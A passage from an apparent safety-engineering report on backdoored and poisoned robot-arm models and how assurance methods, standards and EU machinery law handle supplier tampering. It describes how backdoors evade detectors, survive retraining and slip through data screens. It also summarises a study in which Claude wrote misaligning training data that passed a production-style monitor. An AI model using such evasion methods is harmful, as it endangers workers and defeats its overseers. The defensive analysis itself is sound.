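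| Backdoor | Cube sorting | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|
| State Backdoor | 98% | 96% |
| BadVLA | 98% | 99% |
| Joint readings and code word | 1% | 9% |
| Joint readings, image pattern and code word | 3% | 18% |

Syeda and Elmahallawy designed the attacks in the last two rows so that a second code word would switch off the malicious behaviour even with the physical trigger present. Detection rates generally fall when the attacker designs the backdoor to evade detection.

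Two detectors did catch both new attacks on both tasks. One replayed the same triggered input and checked whether the bad action recurred, and the other compared the overall distribution of actions with the normal one. When Syeda and Elmahallawy repeated the work on OpenVLA, adapted with LoRA, the distribution test missed the attacks, while the replay test caught them on three of the four groups of LIBERO tasks. The backdoors were also less effective on OpenVLA, working in 24% to 50% of cases.

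The lowest figures deserve some caution. Oddly, the triggered actions are close to normal by one measure but very far from normal by another on the same data. For OpenVLA, Syeda and Elmahallawy treat a near-zero distance as confirmation that the *suppressed* behaviour looks normal, so some of the low scores may describe a backdoor that was switched off. They also haven't yet run a trained, backdoored model on a physical arm.

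More importantly for the safety case, these percentages are shares of triggered inputs, measured by researchers who knew the trigger, so none of them is a value of *d*. An integrator who doesn't know the trigger may never show the detector a triggered input, and then even a detector with a 98% detection rate would not reveal the hidden behaviour before installation. A detector that runs while the arm works avoids this problem, but its first warning may come after the arm has started to misbehave.

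False alarms matter too. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of altered models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If 1% of models are altered, only about 15% of its alarms will be correct. An integrator who receives mostly false alarms will probably start dismissing alarms, so anyone proposing a detector for the factory arm should measure its false-alarm rate on clean models adapted to that arm.

### Screening the training data

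Another approach is to find the altered data before anyone trains on it. This requires access to the data, which an integrator who downloads a finished adapter often won't have. It also requires a very thorough screen. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents compromised language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights to a similar degree, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

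An attacker who needs to get 250 malicious documents past a screen must submit about 2,500 if the screen catches 90% of such documents, and about 25,000 if it catches 99%. That is a real obstacle unless the attacker can make documents that the screen is unusually likely to miss.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested what happens when an attacker can practise against a monitor. They instructed Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would make a small language model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in ways its developers don't want. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. With enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The contest was deliberately one-sided, and such monitors are only one of several defences at Anthropic.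 A real attacker might not have a copy of the screen, but anyone could get one if the hub or the integrator took it from a public source.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates another weakness of checking each supplier's data separately. Clarke and colleagues told a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a copy of the original model trained only on them never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 harmless lists written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model gave German answers to 72% of questions mentioning Michael and never did so for anyone else.

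Their explanation is that the number task and the name always appear together in the 5,000 poisoned lists, so the training process mostly links the German to the task. The harmless lists contain the task without the name or any influence from German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this in a simple regression model:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀))

Here *L* is the share of the hidden behaviour that the trained model learns, *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones. The value *q*, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. The constants *a* and *c* represent how difficult it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give an *L* of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched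 clean lists raises it to about 76%, while unrelated data leaves it at 3%.

The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. When its training data included 500 mislabelled digits with a white patch in one corner, the classifier misread 9.8% of other patched digits as the attacker wanted. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits raised that to 60.5%. The effect was smaller in a language model, where misaligned responses rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

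Clarke and colleagues used only the classifier and two small language models, and they made the poisoned data themselves, so their rates shouldn't be applied to robot demonstrations. But their finding undermines the argument that a set of examples is safe to add because a model trained on it alone behaved normally. A reviewer should instead test a model trained on the complete mixture, and the test still has to include the trigger.

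### Retraining on clean data

Retraining a finished model on clean data differs from mixing clean data into the original training, and it greatly weakens some backdoors. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, a simple older attack called BadNet had an average success rate of only 7.8% after clean fine-tuning, though their own INFUSE attack survived. Clarke and colleagues describe similar results for language models. Further training on harmless data suppressed misaligned behaviour on ordinary prompts, but the behaviour returned when a prompt contained cues from the original training.

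Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer, so that its outputs stay the same and gradient descent no longer changes it. An integrator who tried to train such a model to handle castings would notice that the training had no effect, so this exact version would be hard to pass off as a normal base model. Goldwasser and colleagues add that most natural versions of the signature backdoor also persist through gradient descent.

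In practice, the integrator can't tell whether retraining worked, because a model that has kept its backdoor will pick up castings as normally as one that has lost it until the trigger appears. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a remedy that doesn't depend on detection, in which random noise is added to each input several times and the outputs are averaged. This can neutralise triggers that change the input only slightly. A mug on the bench changes much more of the image, and enough noise to hide the mug would probably hide the castings as well.

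### What the evidence is still good for

Testing and scanning are still useful, because not every attacker is skilled and many won't know which checks the integrator uses. Acceptance tests and retraining will stop some crude tampering, and a data screen makes the attacker prepare more material or get hold of the screen first. Getting past all of these takes more skill, time and access, which probably reduces the number of people who could succeed.

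The safety case should therefore include this evidence but claim only what it supports. For example, it could say: "In 3,000 independent picks under the listed conditions, the arm had no dangerous failures. With 95% confidence, its rate of dangerous failure under those conditions is below 0.1% per pick." It should not say that testing shows the model contains no backdoor, and it should state separately that the failure rate does not cover inputs chosen by someone who altered the model.

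For a scan, the integrator should record the tool and its version, the kinds of backdoor its developers tested it on, its detection and false-alarm rates in those tests, and whether the attackers in the tests were trying to evade it. If nobody has measured *d* for attackers who know about the scan, the safety case shouldn't put a number on how much a clean result reduces the risk of tampering.

The listed conditions need to be specific enough that someone at the factory can tell when they no longer hold. For this arm, they would include the instruction, the starting position, the lighting and the kinds of object allowed on the bench. If a supervisor later rewords the instruction or brings in a new type of crate, the arm is working in conditions that the 3,000 picks did not cover, whether or not anyone has tampered with the arm.

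## How safety arguments for machine learning treat an attacker

A safety case for a learned controller relies on test results and on records of what data the developers used, how they trained the model and who checked the result. The second premise of the factory arm's safety case is that nobody has falsified these records, most of which come from outside developers.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, turns such records into a safety argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages that run alongside development. Each stage ends with an argument template in Goal Structuring Notation, which the engineer completes with evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a stop-sign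 detector for a self-driving car.

AMLAS is mainly meant for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. A vision-language-action model learns from demonstrations in much the same way, so the AMLAS stages apply to it fairly well. But Paterson and colleagues had components like image classifiers in mind, and say that generative models such as large language models are not their main concern.

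### The six stages

| Stage | Evidence required | What the engineer takes on trust | What tampering could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Descriptions of the machine, its surroundings and the component, and the safety requirements the component must meet | The description matches the component | The description leaves out the hidden behaviour |
| Requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness | Errors come from the model's honest limitations | An altered model can meet every target |
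| Data | Three datasets, a log of how the team produced them, and validation results | The people who recorded and labelled the data tried to get it right | A few altered demonstrations can pass the checks |
| Learning | A log of the model type, settings and tools, plus internal test results | The log is true and complete | A base model or adapter brings in behaviour that the log does not record |
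| Verification | Tests on data the developers have not seen, and formal proofs where possible | The test inputs represent later use | The model passes unless a test includes the trigger |
| Deployment | Integration tests, monitoring and a log of expected errors | Engineers can predict how the model will fail | Nobody has designed a response to the hidden behaviour |

At the requirements stage, AMLAS counts a security requirement as a safety requirement only if it covers behaviour that can "influence the safety criticality of the ML output". A backdoor that makes a robot arm swing at a worker qualifies, so an engineer could use this rule to demand evidence that nobody has altered the weights. But AMLAS makes only performance and robustness requirements compulsory, and robustness means coping with inputs that are "different but similar" to the training data, so an engineer could follow the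 guidance fully without considering tampering.

The deployment stage lists "adversarial behaviours" among the possible causes of erroneous inputs. This would cover a printed patch but not a backdoor, because a backdoor's fault is in the weights rather than the input.

At the data stage, the engineer checks whether the data are relevant to the task, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues suggest having experts check a subset of the data for accuracy. If an attacker has altered 20 of an adapter's 500 demonstrations, a reviewer who watches 25 chosen at random has about a 35% chance of seeing none of the altered ones. A reviewer who does see one might not recognise it, since some attacks use demonstrations that look normal.

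Completeness is harder to use against an attacker, because engineers measure it against a list of things they expect to vary. One AMLAS example has 16,856 combinations to cover, from 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion. The occlusion levels record how much of a sign is hidden but not what is hiding it, so a dataset could cover every combination without including the sticker an attacker chose as a trigger.

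Verification is more adversarial. A separate team collects difficult test data and keeps it from the developers so that they can't tune the model to pass. This secrecy is a good defence against overfitting, but someone planting a backdoor doesn't need to see the test data, because the trigger is unlikely to be in it.

### Weights that somebody else trained

Version 1 of AMLAS requires engineers who reuse existing datasets to explain why the data suit the new setting, but it has no equivalent guidance for reusing weights. The later worked example does reuse weights. Paterson and colleagues suggest starting the stop-sign detector from a model that was part of an autonomous truck's vision system, to save time and computing costs. They reason that the two vehicles see similar driving scenes, so the truck's weights should be close to those the new detector needs.

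That is a good reason to expect the weights to be useful, but it would apply equally to a backdoored truck model. The example leaves out who trained the truck's model and how the engineer would know that nobody had altered it. Further training on stop signs might not remove the backdoor, as the INFUSE experiments showed.

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, cover the whole machine rather than just its learned parts. They say that if a third-party component, such as a sensor, can't fully meet its safety requirements, the designer should change the rest of the system to compensate, then revise the requirements. This works for limitations the designer knows about, but a supplier who has planted a backdoor in a model will not disclose it.

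SACE also warns that identical components fail in the same way, so a backup should differ from what it backs up, for instance by coming from a different team. A different team may not be enough for learned controllers, because two companies could independently adapt the same base model, and both controllers could then carry its backdoor. An integrator who wants one controller to check another should find out whether the two controllers share a base model, or even a visual encoder.

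### What the integrator cannot show

Even if everyone involved with the factory arm has been honest, the integrator can't complete the AMLAS argument, because it has no access to the base model's training data. It can't show that those data were relevant, complete, accurate or balanced, and it has no log of how they were collected. Unless the developer published a detailed training record, the integrator also can't justify the base model's settings or training process. The adapter poses the same problem on a smaller scale, though its developer might agree to share a few hundred demonstrations.

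Open training data would be of limited help to an integrator. If each of OpenVLA's 970,000 demonstrations lasted ten seconds, one person would need about 67 forty-hour weeks to watch them all. The integrator would also need evidence that the public copy matched the data used in training, and would still know nothing about the data used to train OpenVLA's ready-made language model and visual encoder.

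The integrator can still support some claims. It can define what the arm must do, test it at the bench and monitor it in use. It can also show that its test data are independent of the training data by recording the test data after the base model and adapter came out.

This makes the argument depend mostly on testing, which Hawkins and colleagues don't consider enough. In AMLAS, test results support the claim that the model meets its safety requirements, but the engineer must also justify confidence in the data and the training process, as developers do for conventional software. By that standard, the factory arm's safety case has a gap even if we ignore attackers.

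*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier safety case for the Quanser QCar, a small research car. That safety case applied three of the AMLAS stages to an existing controller, concentrating on hazards, requirements and deployment. This is a sensible way to assess a finished controller, but it provides little evidence about whether the people who trained it were honest. Other people building on finished models are likely to face the same gap.

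### Other ways of making the argument

Imrie and colleagues adapt AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from a reward. Because a simulator usually generates the experience, they replace the three fixed datasets with plans for training, testing and verification. In their example, a simulated delivery vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and stay in unsafe zones for no more than 20 time steps. It met both requirements from random starting positions, with 60.8% success and an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. When the verification team started it near an obstacle, it failed both, with success falling to 57.6% and time in unsafe zones rising to 23.5 steps.

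This is a good demonstration of targeted testing, but the team had an obvious target, since anyone might guess that starting near an obstacle would be difficult. An attacker can choose a trigger unrelated to the task. The method includes a search for reward hacking, in which a controller earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour, but it doesn't consider deliberate tampering, even though an attacker could also tamper with the simulator. If the controller were trained and tested in the same altered simulator, the tests could miss the fault that the simulator had introduced.

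Dong and colleagues designed their statistical method for already trained classifiers. An integrator could therefore use it with fewer of the supplier's records, although it would need adapting for a controller that produces motions rather than labels. The method accounts for adversarial examples, slightly changed inputs that cause errors. Dong and colleagues argue that the proportion of such inputs matters in practice, rather than whether any exist, because every real application tolerates some risk. Like the method's operational profile, this proportion means little once an attacker can choose the inputs.

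*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces how a weakness in a model leads to harm. Limitations in the training data or design leave the model with an "insufficiency", and certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose it and cause an error. The error becomes dangerous if later processing doesn't catch it. In one of Burton's examples, a pedestrian detector gives false alarms because of a chance correlation in its training data. Someone who poisons a dataset creates such a correlation on purpose, so the same chain of events describes a backdoor quite well.

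Burton, however, treats deliberate attacks as manipulated inputs. He leaves faults in the software and hardware that run the model to functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508. A backdoored model fits neither category well, because the input can be genuine and the computer can run the model correctly.

The mathematics shows more precisely where a backdoor can slip through. Burton first writes the safety requirement as a contract:

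for every input *i*, if *A*(*i*) is true, then *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) is true

A safety contract for a learned controller requires a safe output for every input that meets the stated assumptions about the surroundings. If the assumptions allowed for a mug on the bench, a controller that swung at the worker on seeing one would break the contract. But nobody can check every input, so Burton requires only that the probability of a safe output, among inputs that meet the assumptions, reach a set threshold. A controller with a backdoor can satisfy this condition if its trigger is rare enough in ordinary use.

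The strict contract also has a loophole. If the integrator assumes that only castings and listed crates will be on the bench, an input with a mug in it violates that assumption, so the contract holds whatever the arm does. Burton says that a safety case needs a separate argument that the assumptions remain true in use, but he doesn't develop one. At the factory, that argument would have to cover who keeps other objects off the bench and whether they could stop someone from deliberately putting one there.

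*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes ISO/PAS 8800, an industry document then still in development, as guidance for AI functions in road vehicles, so that document is not aimed at factory arms. For autonomous machinery, the same work refers to a German application rule, VDE-AR-E 2842-61. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is also built around a safety case.

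### The altered base model as a defeater

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt an argument a defeater. Some defeaters contradict the argument's claim, such as a video of a robot arm hitting somebody when the claim is that the arm is safe. Others discredit the evidence, such as proof that a supplier invented its test log. Others show that the evidence, even if genuine, might not support the claim, for example because the tests took place in different lighting. An author who writes defeaters into the safety case must either answer them or admit that they remain open.

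One defeater for the factory arm would be that the supplier altered the base model to make the arm move dangerously when a chosen cue appears. This would discredit the supplier's records, and clean tests would no longer support the claim that the arm is safe in use. A single dishonest supplier can therefore undermine two lines of support that the integrator may have thought were separate. The defeater doesn't prove that the arm is unsafe, since the scanner might stop it in time.

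| Possible answer | How far it answers the defeater |
|---|---|
| The supplier's digital signature on the model | Not at all, because the supplier could sign an altered model |
| The supplier's training records | Only as far as somebody independent can check them |
| Clean acceptance tests | Very little, unless they probably included the cue |
| Somebody else repeats the training and gets a matching model | Strongly, if the data and code were clean and the match is close |
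| A safety-rated scanner and protective stop | It does not refute the defeater but may prevent the injury |

The integrator should write a separate defeater for each supplier, because the answers may differ. Someone might be able to repeat the adapter's training in a few days, but repeating the base model's could cost far more than the whole installation. For the language model inside the base model, the integrator may have no good answer.

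### Whether a separate security argument can fill the gap

Users of these methods can fairly reply that no single method has to cover everything. AMLAS covers only the learned component, and Hawkins and colleagues tell readers to use it with other standards. It is also modular. At the scoping stage, for example, the argument rests on the assumption that engineers have identified the right safety requirements for the component, and the safety case for the whole machine must support that assumption. An engineer could treat tampering the same way, by stating as an assumption that nobody has altered the model and leaving security specialists to support it. This seems better than asking safety engineers to become experts on backdoors.

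But a security specialist can only support an assumption that somebody has written down. The AMLAS argument patterns state the assumption about safety requirements but not an assumption that suppliers are honest. AMLAS gives examples of standards and guidelines to use alongside it, which cover aircraft development, clinical trials, road vehicles and autonomous systems, but none is primarily about security. SACE leaves learned components to AMLAS and does not list security among the matters outside its scope, which are safety management during operation, groups of cooperating machines, and legal and ethical questions. A team could therefore follow both documents with each specialist believing that somebody else was dealing with tampering.

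The worked examples don't fill this gap. Paterson and colleagues justify the truck's weights by the similarity of the driving scenes. Neither Imrie and colleagues' delivery vehicle example nor Burton's pedestrian detector example includes an argument about poisoned data or backdoors, although Burton's includes training against adversarial inputs. Some researchers have begun to connect the two fields. *The Safety of Autonomy* cites work that extends failure mode and effects analysis, a standard way of listing how components can fail, to machine learning and its cybersecurity problems. A list of possible attacks would be a useful start, but the safety case would still need evidence that each one has been addressed.

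Software may also make it harder to include tampering in a safety argument. According to the University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022), the first version of the tool for building AMLAS arguments limited how far users could change the argument patterns, though its developers planned to relax the limit later. An engineer using that version might have to keep the argument about tampering in a separate document, where a reviewer could easily miss it.

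The integrator can deal with part of the problem by stating an assumption near the top of the argument about the learned controller: "Nobody has deliberately altered the base model, the adapter, or the data and tools used to make them." The argument should also name the person responsible for supporting this assumption. If nobody can support it, it should stay in the safety case, marked as unsupported, so that the factory's owner can see what the claims about the controller depend on.

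## What functional-safety standards and machinery law require

If a standard or law required someone to support the assumption that nobody altered the model, the integrator could more easily find that support. The factory's owner might also expect the robot's certificate to settle whether anyone altered it.

### What a certificate covers

An industrial robot often comes with a certificate for its safety functions, such as the protective stop. The certificate confirms that a testing body found that a named version of the hardware and safety software reaches a stated performance level or SIL. Because the testing body never examined the factory arm's learned model, the certificate for the arm's safety controller would still be true if somebody altered the model, and it is not evidence that the model is sound.

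The CE marking on machinery sold in Europe covers more, but usually with less outside checking. Its rules will come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, under which the marking is the manufacturer's own indication that a machine meets the legal requirements. A robot arm sold without a gripper or a task is normally "partly completed machinery", because it cannot yet perform a specific application. The integrator who builds it into a working installation becomes the manufacturer of the finished machine, and the integrator's declaration covers all of it, including the learned controller. If a backdoor in the adapter made the arm dangerous enough to break the legal requirements, the declaration would be false even though the integrator signed it in good faith.

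### What the technical standards say about attackers

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires engineers to include reasonably foreseeable malevolent and unauthorised actions in their hazard analysis. It recommends a separate analysis of any security threats they identify, and leaves the methods to security standards. An engineer who thinks a backdoored model is reasonably foreseeable therefore has to include it in the hazard analysis, but IEC 61508 provides no technique for detecting one.

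The standard also has rules for reusing software that somebody else wrote. A developer can show that the supplier followed the standard, that the software has a long enough record of safe use, or that a later assessment makes up for whatever the supplier left out. The supplier of an open-weight robot model is unlikely to have followed IEC 61508, and neither a record of safe use nor a later assessment is likely to reveal a backdoor whose trigger has not appeared. However, these rules apply only to software that a safety function relies on, so an integrator can avoid them by keeping the learned controller out of the safety functions.

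ISO 13849-1 has a similar limit. It covers the safety-related parts of a control system, while security measures are covered in other documents. A robot can have a protective stop rated PL d even if its controller has no rating.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect robot safety. They mainly concern whether a cyberattack could put people at risk and how to prevent unauthorised access. They would help against someone who connects to the arm and overwrites its files, but would do little about an adapter that an authorised integrator installs without knowing that somebody has altered it.

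IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, deals with attackers much more directly. It grades protection by security levels, from 1 for casual or accidental misuse to 4 for a skilled, well-resourced and highly motivated attacker. Many of its requirements concern who can connect to a system, what they can change, and how the owner would find out, but somebody who alters a base model on its developer's computers never has to connect to the factory. The part on development, IEC 62443-4-1, is more useful here because it requires developers to manage the security risks of components they obtain from outside. Developers can check ordinary software components against lists of known vulnerabilities, but a backdoor in a model's weights won't be on any list until somebody finds it.

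ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers AI and functional safety. It sorts uses of AI by their relation to the safety function. AI may perform the function, or engineers may use it only as a development tool. AI outside the function may still affect it indirectly, for instance by making the function act more often, or may have no effect on it. The factory arm's controller can have an indirect effect even though the scanner takes no commands from it, so it doesn't belong in the last group. A hostile controller could keep driving the arm towards people and so make the protective stop act far more often than its designer expected. TR 5469 offers guidance rather than requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would add requirements, but it was still in draft in 2026.

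### What the Machinery Regulation requires

Most of these standards are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them binding. The Machinery Regulation is binding throughout the EU and replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Annex III of the Regulation lists the essential health and safety requirements, and two of its sections deal with deliberate attack.

Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", requires the manufacturer to identify the software and data critical to the machine's compliance with the safety requirements, and to protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show, at any time, which installed software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration. Connecting another device to the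 machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand, where the circumstances and risks call for it, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". Faults in the hardware or the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. The settings must not change in a way that could be dangerous, including through changes the machine makes while learning. The manufacturer must also enable a log of interventions and of uploaded safety software versions for five years after each upload, so that authorities can request it.

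These rules work much better against changes made on the robot than against changes made before delivery.

| Requirement | Adapter altered before the integrator downloads it | Adapter altered on the arm after installation |
|---|---|---|
| Protect critical software and data | Little help, because the integrator protects the altered file | Should make the change difficult |
| Show which software is installed | Lists the altered file under its expected name | May reveal a version that nobody approved |
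| Collect evidence of changes | Records an ordinary installation | Should record the change |
| Withstand foreseeable malicious attempts | Applies if this kind of tampering is foreseeable | Applies if this kind of tampering is foreseeable |
| Keep faults in the logic from causing hazardous situations | Applies whatever the cause | Applies whatever the cause |

People could reasonably disagree about whether a backdoor in a downloaded model is foreseeable. Given the published experiments and the harmful files already found on a public hub, a competent manufacturer ought to have considered the risk. A manufacturer could reply that the known robot backdoors all come from research, and that recital 25 of the regulation calls only for proportionate measures. That reply seems weak for an arm that works beside people, and it will get weaker as more research appears.

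The rule about faults in the control logic may matter more, because it does not depend on foreseeability or on who caused the fault. A backdoor that makes the arm swing at a worker is such a fault. The manufacturer can comply either by keeping the fault out or by ensuring it can't cause a hazardous situation. Keeping it out is much harder to demonstrate when someone else trained the model.

It's also unclear whether a file of weights is software or data. The duty to protect covers both, but the duty to collect evidence of changes mentions only software and its configuration. A manufacturer could argue that weights are just numbers, so the machine need not record their replacement. That would be odd, since replacing the weights changes what the arm does at least as much as editing a program would. The European Commission may settle such questions in its official guide to the regulation. KAN,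 a German organisation that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, reports in *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* that the Commission plans to publish the guide by January 2027 and that one of its five working groups is working on protection against corruption.

### Rules for machines that learn

Section 1.2.1 has extra rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. If software performs a safety function, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

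Annex I of the regulation sets stricter rules for machine-learning systems that perform a safety function and have self-evolving behaviour. The manufacturer has to involve an independent assessment body, whether the system is a safety component sold separately or is built into a machine.

The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". A controller that keeps learning at the bench clearly qualifies. The factory arm's status is less certain, because its weights were learned but stay fixed between updates. The independent assessment requirement probably would not apply to this arm anyway, because its learned controller has no safety function. If the integrator replaced the laser scanner with a camera and a neural network that detects people, the requirement might well apply, and poisoned training data could then disable the protection.

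### When a new adapter means a new assessment

The manufacturer assesses a machine before it goes on sale or into service, but its software may change many times afterwards. The regulation expects the original risk assessment to cover updates that the manufacturer already foresees. Other changes require a new conformity assessment only if they amount to a "substantial modification", which has four conditions:

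- Somebody changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine now needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or mechanically strong.

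Whoever makes the modification must carry out the new assessment, but does not have to repeat tests on machines in the same installation that the change does not affect.

Suppose the factory's owner installs a new version of the adapter a year later, and it contains a backdoor. If the integrator had planned for adapter updates in general, the change is not a substantial modification, whatever the file contains. Otherwise, the owner has to decide whether the new adapter increases a risk. Because the owner can't see the backdoor, they find no reason to add guards and conclude that no new assessment is necessary. The definition works reasonably well for legitimate changes with visible effects, such as a stronger motor, but hidden changes can easily go unassessed.

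It also does little against outsiders, because an intruder who overwrites the adapter won't carry out a conformity assessment, even if the change counts as a substantial modification.

The integrator can narrow the gap by describing foreseen updates precisely. A good description would name the developer, the base model and the tests that each new version must pass before anybody uses it beside a worker; "adapter updates" alone is too broad. The owner would then know that an adapter from any other source is outside the original assessment, without first having to decide whether it is dangerous.

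### EN 50742

The regulation sets goals and leaves most technical details to harmonised standards. Once the EU has listed a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. CENELEC, a European standards organisation for electrical engineering, has been preparing EN 50742 to support Section 1.1.9. In December 2025, it published a draft for comment, *Safety of machinery*. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, a final draft was in its formal vote on 5 October 2026, so manufacturers still had no finished standard to follow with less than four months left before the regulation applies.

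The December draft gives manufacturers two approaches. Approach A is for machinery developed without IEC 62443. The manufacturer analyses the threats to the machine and gives each safety function a safety-related security level, from SRSL0 to SRSL3, which determines how much protection it needs. The level depends on how exposed the machine is, how capable the attacker might be and how much time they would have. IBF Solutions describes SRSL0 as suitable for completely isolated networks, and SRSL3 as the level for a significant or critical attack potential. Approach B is for manufacturers who already use IEC 62443, and takes its requirements for development, whole systems and components from that series.

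Approach B may be somewhat better against supply chain tampering because of the IEC 62443 rules on outside components. The measures that IBF Solutions lists include switching off unnecessary network services, checking that commands come from an authorised source, and secure boot, which lets a machine start only software its manufacturer has signed. None of these would stop an altered adapter that the integrator had signed without knowing about the alteration.

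The draft's scope also leaves out the places where this tampering is likely to occur, because it includes a machine's interfaces to external systems and services but not the systems and services themselves. For the factory arm, the public hub, the adapter developer's computers and any rented training hardware would all be external. An integrator could secure every connection to the hub and still download a backdoored model from it. The draft does cover the development stage of a machine's life, so an assessor could argue that the integrator should check where a model comes from before building it into the machine. A clearer requirement would be better than relying on that argument.

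The draft does not address the role of the machine's user or apply to machinery installed before its publication. According to the summary on iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026), a page that sells the draft, EN 50742 is meant to address Section 1.1.9 and only two points of Section 1.2.1, those on malicious attempts and on logs. Following it would therefore create no presumption that the machine meets the rule about faults in the control logic, the rule that applies most clearly to a backdoored controller.

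### Whether an attack can create a new hazard

The introduction to the December draft states without qualification that vulnerabilities "cannot create new hazards". On this view, an attacker might push a machine outside its safe limits or weaken its safety functions, but the hazards already existed. This makes sense for a conventional machine such as a press, because a designer who has dealt with the crushing hazard has dealt with most of the harm an attacker could cause.

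A robot arm with a learned controller can do many more things. The statement is still true in one sense, because an altered model can't lengthen the arm or strengthen its motors. If the integrator's risk assessment covered every motion the arm can physically make, with every object it could pick up, tampering would add no hazards to the list. But a risk assessment naturally begins with the machine's task. The integrator may have assessed an arm that carries castings from a bin to a fixture and opens its gripper only at those two places.

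An altered model could open the gripper in mid-swing. A casting released horizontally at three metres per second from a height of 1.5 metres lands about 1.7 metres away, possibly on somebody who was too far away for the scanner to slow the arm. The model could also make the arm pick up a sharp tool that a worker left on the bench, or stack castings where they will later fall. These examples are hypothetical, but BackdoorVLA made a real arm carry out tasks the attacker chose.

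The draft's statement would be safer as an instruction to the risk assessor to list hazards based on everything the arm can do, rather than on what it is supposed to do. Once the assessor has done that, it is more or less true that an attack can't add a new hazard. CENELEC warned that the December wording could change, but IBF Solutions' October account still describes the standard as a way to maintain safety functions the manufacturer has already identified, rather than to find new hazards.

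### Whether anyone can predict an attack

The same introduction states that nobody can predict how likely someone is to exploit a vulnerability, and that manufacturers can assess the risk only by its impact on functional safety. This reasoning applies well to supply chain tampering, so a sensible approach is to assume the attack has happened and ask what the machine would do.

But the manufacturer still has to rank attacks to choose a security level. This is not necessarily a contradiction, because the chance that somebody tries an attack is different from the chance that the attempt succeeds. Engineers can say something useful about the chance of success by comparing an attacker's skills with the effort required. IBF Solutions blurs this distinction when it associates SRSL3 with an attack that is highly probable or almost guaranteed.

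The criteria themselves are a bigger problem for learned controllers. Exposure and available time are good measures of how easily somebody could attack a finished machine, but somebody altering a base model works before the machine exists and may have months. If the factory arm had no network connection, its safety functions might well get SRSL0. The integrator could still have downloaded the adapter from the hub to a workstation and copied it to the arm on a memory stick. A mug on the bench could then trigger it without a network connection.

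### How machinery left the AI Act's direct duties

The EU's most explicit rule about poisoned models is Article 15 of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The article requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take appropriate measures against data poisoning (manipulation of the training data) and model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components used in training). The factory arm's base model is one such pre-trained component.

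Article 15 of the AI Act was originally due to apply directly to machinery with high-risk AI. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed this by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the AI Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a type of secondary legislation. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

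The argument for the change is that it simplifies assessment for manufacturers. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational-risk organisation, gives the example of a machine with an AI system that detects people. Both laws could have applied to it, so its manufacturer might have needed one assessment for the AI component and another for the whole machine. Now a single assessment under the Machinery Regulation should be enough. Machinery inspectors are also more likely than general AI regulators to understand the hazards of a robot arm moving unexpectedly.

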